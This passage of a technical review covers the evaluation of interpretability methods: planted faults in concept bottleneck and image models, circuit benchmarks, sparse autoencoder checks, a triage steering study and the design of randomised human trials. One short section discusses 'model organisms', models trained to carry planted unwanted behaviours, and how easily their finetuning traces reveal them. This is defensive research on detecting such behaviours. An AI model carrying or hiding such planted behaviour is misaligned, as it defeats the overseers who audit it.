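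In another test, Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, and added 1,000 pictures of cups of water labeled "empty cup". When they turned on "Kinkade", the model painted in Van Gogh's style, and when they turned on "empty", it drew a cup that was not empty. They concluded that these results pointed directly to the bad labels. For comparison, they trained Stable Diffusion XL, an ordinary text-to-image model, to make the same mistake with cups, and wrote that it offered no way to understand or correct the error.

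The comparison gives only limited support to the concept bottleneck, because the main clue was the picture itself. A user who asks any text-to-image model for a Kinkade and gets a Van Gogh has the same clue, and would also look through the training images next. The concept probabilities could still help. A full cup with a high probability of "empty" suggests that the model has learned the wrong meaning, rather than that it failed to follow the request. But the accuracy test would miss the swapped painters if the validation labels contain the same swap, because the model can then predict those labels perfectly.

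When Ismail and colleagues scaled aromaticity incorrectly in the protein model, its weights came out near zero and their attempt to control it failed. The failed control added little to the evidence of the weights, because the last layer is linear. If aromaticity's weight for tryptophan is 0.01, raising aromaticity from 0 to 1 adds only 0.01 to tryptophan's score, so control has to fail. The near-zero weights are more informative because training might instead have compensated for the bad scaling by adjusting the weights.

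Reasoning in the other direction, from near-zero weights to a fault, is riskier. Some of the 718 concepts, such as rare species, may have tiny weights even in a healthy model because they carry little information about which amino acid to choose. Anyone using near-zero weights to detect faults would need to know how many healthy concepts also have them. Printing the minimum and maximum of each concept's values before training is a much simpler check that might also have caught this fault.

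### Planted faults in image classifiers

Before working on concept bottlenecks, Julius Adebayo used planted faults to test post-hoc explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. They planted four faults:

| Fault | How they planted it | What the heat maps showed |
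|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods gave importance to the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 is identical) |
| Lost parameters | Replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer | Maps from several methods hardly changed |
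| Wrong kind of input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | Maps often looked like those of a suitable model, though the ranking of pixels was mostly unrelated |

The third result is the most damaging. If a map stays the same after someone destroys part of the network, it cannot reflect that part, and this conclusion does not require a user study.

The first result shows that a fixed rule still leaves room for judgement. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with two targets. One put all the importance on the background, and the other adjusted that target using the method's own map of the background with no animal in it. The choice of target determined whether VarGrad, one of the 15 methods, counted as having found the fault. It scored 0.075 against the first target, nearly the worst result, and 0.98 against the second, the best.

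Unlike the researchers in these tests, users may not know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers for X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the fault, they added the tag, pattern or blur to images that lacked it and measured how often the model switched to the associated class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and healthy if it switched less than 10%.

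When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, but those of healthy models, which ignored the tag, often did too. For dog breeds, the simplest method's map had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map of the tag in the faulty model and 0.76 in the healthy one. Without the healthy model for comparison, 0.71 would have looked like a success. The methods had particular trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it. A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where no heat map can highlight it. In an accompanying experiment with 200 people, none of the explanations led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the faulty models.

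These studies are several years old and concern classifiers, but the problem of knowing where to look also affects concept bottlenecks. Ismail and colleagues examined "red" and aromaticity because they had damaged those concepts. One advantage of a bottleneck is its finite list of named concepts, which lets a program apply the same rule to all 718. This works only if the fault is in a named concept. If a protein model relied on an unlisted property through its unknown channel, the weights of the named concepts might look normal.

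### Data and models with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build the data or the model from scratch, so that they know the right explanation in advance. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, which differ mainly in the position of their arms. Researchers can make colour, rotation or another feature predict the animal's kind, and so control which shortcuts a classifier can learn.

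To test how hard the planted biases were to find, a user study gave thirty participants a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, with no other explanation. Of these participants, 43% noticed a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. Not everyone found the biases from the grid alone, so these rates can serve as a baseline for a new explanation method to beat.

Synthetic images control what a model can learn, but not how it computes the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with known internal mechanisms. They started with simple programs and specified which network components should carry out each step. These components form a circuit, a part of the network that performs a particular task.

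During training, they ran the network on one input while replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input. They trained the network to change its output in the same way as the program's output would change if the corresponding variable were replaced. They also replaced the activity of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second step, the network could pass the first test while computing part of the result outside the circuit. The 16 models they used for evaluation passed both tests on all validation examples.

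This made it possible to rank methods that search for circuits. An earlier comparison relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, and found little difference between two of the methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. With known circuits, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But they also noticed that their training left the models with very small gradients, which could explain why methods that depend on gradients did poorly. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how they planted the circuits.

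The models are also tiny, and each does one task, so a method that works on them may still fail on a large language model. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model either.

Tests with known answers have also shown that a common score for sparse autoencoders is misleading. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers often judge the autoencoder by how well this sum reconstructs the original state. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Three kinds of autoencoder reproduced 67% to 73% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found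 the same mismatch between reconstruction and feature recovery in larger and more realistic artificial data.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

A planted fault may leave a stronger trace than a natural one. Safety researchers often study "model organisms", models they train to show a particular unwanted or unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 of these, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after the extra training, using text unrelated to the planted behaviour. An automated agent could use these differences to identify what the training had been for, and it did much better than agents without access to the model's internals.

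The researchers were cautious about this apparent success for interpretability, because training on a single narrow behaviour had left a trace so strong that it obscured the effects of ordinary chat training. They expected realistic training on varied data to leave much weaker traces, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) supports this caution, finding that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it into the model.

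Randomised labels and badly scaled values are also concentrated faults, because each corrupts a whole concept. A more realistic fault in the protein model might come from a database that mislabels toxicity in one family of bacteria. Such a fault could leave the weights for the toxicity concept almost unchanged.

### From detection to repair

A developer who has found a fault still has to remove it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies bird classifiers that rely on the background. People or an automated judge chose the concepts to remove, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. After ordinary retraining, the classifier relied on new misleading cues in place of the old ones. After retraining with CBDebug, a method that uses the feedback on concepts to identify the training examples at fault, it relied on concepts about the birds themselves.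 Detection was equally good in both cases, so only the result after retraining could show whether the repair had worked.

Researchers have also tried to automate tests of repair. In one benchmark, they train a small classifier on biased data in which, for example, all doctors are men. They then delete the autoencoder features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin (2026) checked this benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that when many features were deleted, scores fell as the autoencoders were trained for longer. At these settings, better autoencoders also scored worse on artificial data with known features. Chanin advised against using the benchmark, so tests need to be checked even when they use a planted fault and a fixed rule.

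The most direct evidence on repairing a generative concept bottleneck comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*. They tried to correct mistakes that two models already made in medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent attention), rather than faults planted for the test. The models were Steerling-8B, the concept bottleneck language model from the previous section, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a conventional language model.

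The models generated a recommendation for each of 400 short cases. Physicians had judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were benign. A program searched each recommendation for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as detected if it found one. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen detected 65 (45%).

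Basu and colleagues then tried four kinds of intervention:

- For Steerling, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set them to fixed values. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.
- For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the 400 cases, found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of detected hazards.
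- They read Qwen's intermediate layers as if each were about to produce a word. Words such as "emergency" never came close to the top, so they pushed layer 22 in the direction that separated detected from missed hazards.
- They trained linear probes to recognise hazards from Qwen's internal state, and pushed the layer where the probe worked best (layer 23) in the same kind of direction.

Steerling's results cover the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician, and Qwen's cover all 144.

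| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high but realistic level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
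| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random push at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random push at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best result was a net gain of 15 cases, which left 76% of Qwen's misses uncorrected. This result may be too favourable, because Basu and colleagues calculated the direction of the push from the same cases on which they tested it. They ran out of computing time to test a random push at strength 10. They also left benign cases out of the comparison, so it doesn't show whether the push caused more false alarms.

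Choosing relevant concepts in Steerling worked no better than choosing random ones. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the concept layer's small influence. They found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01 and that the steered concepts were almost equally active in detected hazards (0.053) and missed ones (0.051), so setting these activations to zero changes very little.

Chance may explain much of why so many answers changed. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and the researchers mention switching it off only for the pushes at layers 22 and 23. Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If it answered every case again at random with that success rate, about 30 of the 85 misses would become detections and about 30 of the 47 detections would become misses. The random concepts changed 26 misses and 29 detections. A real second run would change fewer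 answers than this random model predicts, because some cases are easier than others, but the study needed a second run without any intervention to measure how many change by chance.

Steerling also had little skill at the task before any edits. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases. The version tested appears to have been the base model, without training to follow instructions, and its named concepts came from general text rather than a medical list. The experiment is good evidence that editing named concepts does not automatically correct errors, but weaker evidence about whether an expert could debug a Steerling model that performed the task well.

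The probes seemed to show that Qwen already had the right answer inside it. Given a random hazard and a random benign case, the best probe ranked the hazard higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues compared this figure with the 45% of hazards that Qwen reported, and called the difference of 53 percentage points a gap between knowledge and action.

They suggest several reasons this information did not produce corrections. Later layers may undo a change made at one layer. The decision to warn the patient may depend on many internal factors that a single direction cannot capture. Qwen may also never use the information the probes detect.

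The gap is probably smaller than 53 points, because one percentage measures how well pairs are ranked and the other measures the share of hazards caught. The probe was also already at 96% in the first layer, which suggests that the wording of the cases reveals much of the answer before the model has done much processing. The source of a case was another clue, since 132 of the 144 hazards came from the physician-written set, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would score about 83%.

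The scoring program also missed valid warnings, such as advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the reported gap to 25 points. About half of the misses that the interventions were meant to correct were therefore scoring errors.

These errors arose naturally, so nobody knows what the right repair would have been. The interventions might have failed because they targeted the wrong concepts, they were too weak, or the model lacked the medical knowledge. A planted fault would help separate these explanations. For example, researchers could train a competent model, teach it to ignore one type of drug interaction, and see whether editing the relevant concept restores its earlier performance.

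### A stricter test

A stricter, blinded version of the aromaticity test on the protein model would address the objection that the researchers knew where to look. One engineer would train 40 small models, leaving 20 healthy and planting one fault in each of the others. A second engineer, who did not know which models were faulty, would apply a fixed rule to the weights of every concept.

Testing the rule on held-out faults would show whether it works only on familiar problems. The second engineer could develop the rule on models with bad scaling and randomised labels, then apply it to models with swapped labels or a few wrong labels.

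Baselines would show whether the concept bottleneck helps. Other engineers could look for the same faults by checking the range of the training values, or by trying to change each property and measuring the result. If engineers using the weights found 15 of the 20 faults and those using these ordinary checks found 14, with two false alarms in each group, the weights would have added very little.

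These precautions do not make planted faults realistic. Held-out faults make the test more realistic only if they resemble natural ones, so the engineers should take some from the records of real training runs that went wrong. Detecting a fault also does not show that the second engineer can repair it. To test repair, that engineer would have to correct and retrain each model, then measure whether control of the damaged property had returned and whether the other properties still responded as before. The baseline for repair would be an engineer who retrains the same faulty models without seeing the weights.

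## How a randomised experiment with people would measure the two properties

The blinded test on faulty protein models compares one engineer who reads the weights with others who run ordinary checks. If the first engineer finds more faults, the weights may have helped, or that engineer may just be better at the job. A randomised experiment separates these possibilities by recruiting many people and randomly assigning some of them to work with the explanation. Suppose a developer claims that the protein model's weight chart lets protein engineers understand and debug the model.

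### What random assignment rules out

A cheaper study that tested ten engineers before and after showing them the chart could mislead, because their scores would probably rise with practice even if the chart were useless. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 online participants to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing a Social Security pension. Participants practised on ten scenarios, saw the correct answer after each, and then took a test on ten more. The average error fell from 2.95 years to 2.52 in the group that also received useful explanations during practice, and from 3.23 to 2.87 in the group without explanations. If the study had included only the first group, its whole 0.43-year improvement would have seemed to come from the explanations, even though participants improved by 0.36 years without them.

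Besides practice, scores could change because the second set of questions is easier or because the developer updates the model between the tests. Comparing engineers who chose to use the chart with those who didn't is also unreliable, because keener engineers may be more likely to choose it. Random assignment balances all these influences across the groups on average, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave the groups unequal, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference it is likely to produce.

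Events after randomisation can still bias a trial. If the chart confuses weaker participants and they drop out, the average score of those who remain will rise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from 2026, therefore recommends analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who ignored the tool. The guidelines deal with trials of access to AI, but most of the advice also applies to trials of explanations. If the chart raises success by 6 percentage points across the whole group but only 60% of the group opened it, the effect on those who opened it is about 10 points (6/0.6), assuming the others gained nothing. The 6-point figure is the better guide to the chart's effect in use.

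### Participants and arms

Participants should belong to the group named in the claim, here protein engineers, and should not have helped build the model. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanations they helped design. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the 2026 guidelines advise measuring expertise and familiarity with AI first, then randomising within each level so that no arm gets most of the experienced participants.

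Four arms (groups that work under different conditions) would cover the main alternatives:

| Arm | What participants see | What a comparison with the chart arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weight chart | The model's outputs and its real weights | – |
| No explanation | The outputs and an empty panel | Whether the chart helps at all |
| Placebo | The outputs and an uninformative chart | Whether the chart's content helps |
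| Rival method | The outputs and another explanation of the same model | Whether the chart is better than the alternatives |

If the developer claims that the concept bottleneck makes the model easier to understand than an ordinary one, the comparison arm should use an ordinary protein model with the best explanation available for it, because any method looks good against a weak alternative. Suh and colleagues found many evaluations in which the competing explanation was clearly worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

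Control participants may also get outside help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools after hours or learn about the task from other participants. In a trial of explanations, they might find the real weight chart online or ask a chatbot to analyse the model. If 30% of the control group gets help as good as the chart, the measured benefit falls from 10 points to 7, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it.

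### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compared an explanation with no explanation, and described a proposal to compare it with a placebo instead. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) also argued for placebos in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, saying that almost any explanation will please people more than none. In their chess experiment, the placebo for a recommended move was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew. The useful explanation was that the move attacked the king and rook at once.

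In the Social Security experiment, the placebo group's average test error was 3.05 years, statistically equivalent (to within half a year) to the 2.87 years of the group without explanations. The group with useful explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

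The same experiment shows why a placebo should not replace the arm without explanations. Useful explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years compared with the placebo but by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, and the second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). But participants given useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than those in either of the other arms. A placebo might do slight harm by taking up time, so a comparison with the placebo alone could overstate the benefit of useful explanations.

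Researchers disagree about what makes a fair placebo. Shymanski and colleagues used a restatement of known facts and rejected random or false explanations as baselines. Others have used random importance scores. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) showed two language models, standing in for human judges, a genuine explanation from a different case. It raised confidence but not accuracy. This finding still needs to be tested on people.

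A chart of textbook values in the same format would be a better placebo for the protein chart than random weights, because biochemists would notice at once if an acidic amino acid had a positive weight for charge. If engineers did equally well with both charts, they would have learned nothing about the model from the real one beyond general biochemistry. The questions would have to include concepts on which the model differs from the textbook, because either chart would lead engineers to the right answer on the others.

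### Tasks and outcomes

To measure understanding, the experimenter asks participants to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. For example, the experimenter might show them a protein sequence with one hidden position and ask which of two amino acids becomes more likely when the user raises hydrophobicity. The protein model computes these probabilities, so the question has an exact answer. For a model that produces free text or images, the experimenter can generate 200 outputs at each of two settings and ask which setting produces a given feature more often. This avoids marking a participant wrong because of one unusual output.

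For debugging, each participant examines several models without knowing how many contain a planted fault. The experimenter records whether the participant flags each model, names the right cause and repairs it. Automated tests that participants cannot see should check each repair. Some models must be healthy, because someone who flags every model will find every fault. Suppose people with the chart flag 80% of faulty models and 40% of healthy ones, while people without it flag 60% and 20%. The chart group finds more faults, but by the standard measure of discrimination (the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a z-score), both groups distinguish faulty models from healthy ones equally well. The chart has only made people more likely to flag any model.

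The analysis of repair times has to account for people who never finish. For example, each group might have ten people and a limit of 60 minutes. With the chart, five people repair the fault in 20 minutes and five in 50. Without it, five repair it in 20 minutes and the other five run out of time. Among those who finished, the average is 35 minutes with the chart and 20 without, so the chart seems to slow people down even though it doubled the number of repairs. The analysis should keep the unfinished attempts and treat each as taking more than 60 minutes, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

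How participants are paid can also affect the results. In a pilot of the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without a mistake, and found that people lost the incentive to think carefully after making one. They then deducted 20% of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake instead. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a pilot study before the main trial.

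### Blinding and preregistration

Participants know whether they have a chart, but if the experiment includes a placebo arm, they need not know whether their chart is real. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should report blinding separately for participants, administrators, graders and analysts. If people grade written diagnoses, they should see the answers in random order, with no sign of which arm each came from, and several graders should mark the same answers to check that they agree. An analyst can work with arms labelled only A, B, C and D until the main analysis is complete.

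Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan for this trial would name one main comparison (chart against placebo), one main outcome for each property, and the rules for excluding participants. Without a plan, a researcher with four arms and outcomes for detection, location, repair, speed and confidence can almost always find a favourable comparison. Honest analysts also make different choices when analysing the same data. According to the 2026 guidelines, when independent researchers reanalysed data from the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original qualitative conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.

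### How many people

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations in each arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, a 5% risk of a false alarm if the explanation has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The formula gives about 388 observations per arm for a rise from 50% to 60%, and about 93 for a rise from 30% to 50%.

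Ten answers from one person are worth less than ten answers from different people, because someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next. If each person does m tasks and the answers correlate at r, the number of observations has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.2, this is 2.8. The trial then needs 388 × 2.8 = 1,086 answers, or about 109 people per arm. The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which raises the numbers further:

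| Success rates | Significance level | Independent observations per arm | People per arm, ten tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 5% | 388 | 109 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.5% | 658 | 185 |
| 30% and 50% | 5% | 93 | 27 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.5% | 159 | 45 |

Giving each person twenty tasks instead of ten would reduce the number of people needed per arm only from 109 to 94, and no number of tasks could reduce it below 78.

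In a more efficient design, each person works with the explanation on half the tasks and without it on the other half, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison. With the same assumptions, a study of about 62 people in total could detect the rise from 50% to 60%, compared with 218 in two separate arms. However, people remember what they learn from an explanation. An engineer who learns from a chart that the model ignores aromaticity will still know this on the next task, so the design suits explanations of single outputs better than explanations of the whole model.

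Existing trials in a neighbouring field are smaller than these calculations require. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had studied how access to AI changes human performance. The median sample in the studies they discussed was 110 people. If that many people were split into two arms and each did ten tasks, with the same correlation, the trial could detect a rise from 50% to about 64%.

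*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach to sample size altogether. After trying out a protocol with volunteers, it concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for such studies. It argued that they should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not depend on a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can reveal things that a success rate hides, such as engineers misreading negative weights. But if a developer claims that a chart helps people find faults, a detailed account of twelve engineers using it can't show whether they would have done as well without it.

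### Tasks are also a sample

A trial with thousands of people but only ten tasks can give the wrong answer, because the tasks may happen to suit the explanation. Suppose the chart helps by 10 points on average, but its benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives the average a standard error of 6.3 points (20/√10), however many people take part. With 40 tasks, this falls to 3.2. Researchers should therefore write a large pool of tasks and give each participant a random selection from it. For the same reason, a debugging trial should include many faults, and both kinds of trial should include several trained models, because a trial on one network is weak evidence about concept bottlenecks in general.

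Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed how much the task can matter. They recruited 796 online workers and showed each one ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with one model in each pair trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data. Participants saw bar charts of the features each model relied on, except in one arm, where the bars were random. They then chose which model would be more accurate on new listings. The new listings were from New York, so the right answer was always the New York model.

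People shown random bars should answer correctly 50% of the time. They did so 49.5% of the time on one version of the data, but 60.2% of the time on a version with eight more features. Dinu and colleagues suggested that people had picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, a strategy that gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs in the first version and six of the ten in the second. SHAP, a popular method for scoring features, reached 69.5% on the second version, which is almost 20 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than random bars.

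### Interpretability as a latent quantity

Dinu and colleagues also questioned what such percentages measure. They argued that nobody can observe interpretability directly, any more than an examiner can observe mathematical ability. Researchers have to infer it from many comparisons, using the statistical models that psychologists apply to test scores. In a simplified form, the model they fitted is:

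Probability of a correct answer = logistic(person's ability + task's easiness + explanation's effect)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. Suppose an explanation adds 0.4 to x. This raises success from 50% to 60% on a task that people get right half the time, but only from 90% to 93% on an easy task. The effect on x is the same, but someone who compared the raw percentages from trials on the two tasks would think the explanation was about three times as useful on the first.

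The fitted model also separates differences between people from differences between tasks. In this experiment, tasks varied much more than people did. Even at the low end of the plausible range for task variation, switching to a task one standard deviation easier would raise a 50% chance of success to 64%, a larger change than most of the explanations or participants' characteristics produced.

This approach improves the analysis of a randomised trial but does not remove the need for one. It also depends on an explanation having roughly the same effect across tasks, which the experiment gave reason to doubt. By the model's estimates, ridge regression, the simplest method, did best on the first version of the data and worst on the second, where SHAP did best. If the ranking of methods reverses with the data, a single scale of interpretability may not exist. Dinu and colleagues acknowledged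 that they had tested only whether novices could use a ranked list of features to tell which of two models was more accurate.

### When a simplified task misleads

Trials often replace the work people do with something quicker to score. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this changes the result. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

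In the simplified version, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and most preferred and trusted the AI that showed similar meals. In the realistic version, 102 other participants made their own judgements with or without the AI's help. Most preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. The simplified task did not reveal this difference in performance, and in the realistic task most people preferred the explanation that led to more errors when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

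They suggest this is because predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it and accept the AI's advice. They noticed a similar effect when they asked 11 people to think aloud during the realistic task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the simplified version had. Researchers who want to know how engineers reason should therefore interview them after the trial, or ask a separate group to think aloud.

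The experiment used a simulated classifier and members of the public, so its figures don't transfer to generative models. It is also weaker evidence against some claims than others. If interpretability includes people's ability to predict a model's behaviour, a prediction test measures part of it directly. The test is a proxy when the developer also claims that the explanation improves decisions or repairs, so a claim of debuggability needs a trial in which people debug a model.

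### Cost, experts and their substitutes

Realistic trials with specialists are expensive, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged that requiring them could slow innovation. In a debugging trial where one repair takes a day, each engineer can do only one or two. By the calculations above, detecting a rise from 30% to 50% with one repair each takes 93 engineers per arm. With 20 per arm, the trial would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

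Few researchers attempt such trials. Besides their overall figure of 0.7%, Suh and colleagues found that of 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing, only 128 (54%) included a test of their own method on people. Of those 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many used students although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security specialists. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found a higher overall share, with one in five including an evaluation with users.

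Students and online workers are good participants for a model that the public will use. For the protein chart, their results could be misleading. They might gain nothing because they have never heard of aromaticity, or gain more than engineers because they start with less knowledge. One compromise is to use students to remove confusing questions and poor chart designs, then run the main trial on fewer engineers and look only for a large effect. If the trial finds nothing, the researchers should report how large a benefit it could have missed. Testing whether the chart helps experts more than novices would take about four times as many participants as testing for a main effect, according to the 2026 guidelines.

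### Models and outputs that change

A company may update a hosted language model halfway through a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and classed only this one as having little or no precedent in other trials. Their interviewees suggested using a versioned snapshot, a copy of the model that stays fixed until the study ends. Researchers can easily do this if they can download the model's weights, but for a hosted model they need the developer's cooperation.

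Using a snapshot of the model keeps the trial valid, but the developer may have replaced that model by the time a careful trial ends. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted in its lessons from a trial of novices in a biology laboratory that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. The result can still be useful if the next model has the same kind of explanation, and researchers can run a smaller follow-up with the same tasks to check whether the benefit remains. They can also test a method of building models, rather than a single product, by training several models in the same way and randomly assigning participants to them.

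Generative models can also give two participants different outputs for the same request. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) review four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. In one, the assistant's delays and invented answers lowered participants' usability scores, so the scores did not reflect the interface alone. The researchers recommend keeping pre-generated outputs as a fallback, restricting the model's instructions for closed tasks, and logging all outputs, delays and failures.

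For tests of understanding, the experimenter can generate all the outputs beforehand, so that participants in every arm see the same ones. Many randomly assigned sets of outputs are better than one, because a single set might happen to make the explanation look good. Debugging is harder to test because people find faults by trying things out, so the model has to run live. The trial then needs enough participants for the random variation to average out.

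### One interface or the model

If engineers do badly with the weight chart, the model may be hard to understand, or the chart may have tiny labels. Dinu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by drawing every explanation as the same style of bar chart. This makes the comparison fairer, but a method that works best as an interactive tool would be at a disadvantage.

Researchers can also vary the interface. In a trial with two models and two interfaces, they would randomly assign each participant to one of the four combinations. If the concept bottleneck model does better with both interfaces, the advantage probably comes from the model. If it does better with only one, the claim has to mention that interface. Using the template for such claims in the 2026 guidelines, the result for the protein chart might read: "Among protein engineers with at least two years' experience, assignment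 to the weight chart raised correct predictions by 8 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14) compared with a textbook chart, in one two-hour session." A broader claim, such as "the model is interpretable", needs further evidence.

### Evaluation during users' own work

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman object to assigned tasks altogether. Doshi-Velez had earlier helped to define the three levels of evaluation, but she and Glassman argue that large language models have changed the problem. Nobody can list all the documents that people will ask a model to summarise, and users disagree about what makes a good summary. One doctor may want a patient's chronic conditions, while another wants warnings about a new treatment. They conclude that tests before release can only flag problems, so passing them is not a reason for confidence in a model.

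Their proposed gold standard is evaluation by users at the moment of use, on tasks they care about, with safeguards against harm. The software would have to support this, for example by having a summarising tool also summarise what it left out, so that a doctor could notice a missing drug interaction. They accept that testing in advance could be enough for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summarising clinical notes in a single hospital department.

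This is a strong objection to treating the result of one trial as permanently valid. But users at work can judge only what they notice. An engineer who overlooks a fault will report that the model worked well, and nobody will know what the same engineer would have found with a different explanation. Researchers can solve this problem in a laboratory by planting faults, but planting them in real work could do harm.

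Random assignment is still possible during people's own work. Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested phased rollouts, in which different groups receive a tool at different times. A company could switch on the weight chart for a random half of its engineers' projects, while the engineers still choose their own tasks. Independent reviewers who don't know which projects had the chart could then check a sample of the finished designs for errors. The reviewers might miss faults too, so the trial would measure the difference in the errors they can find.

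## Human experiments on understanding a generative model

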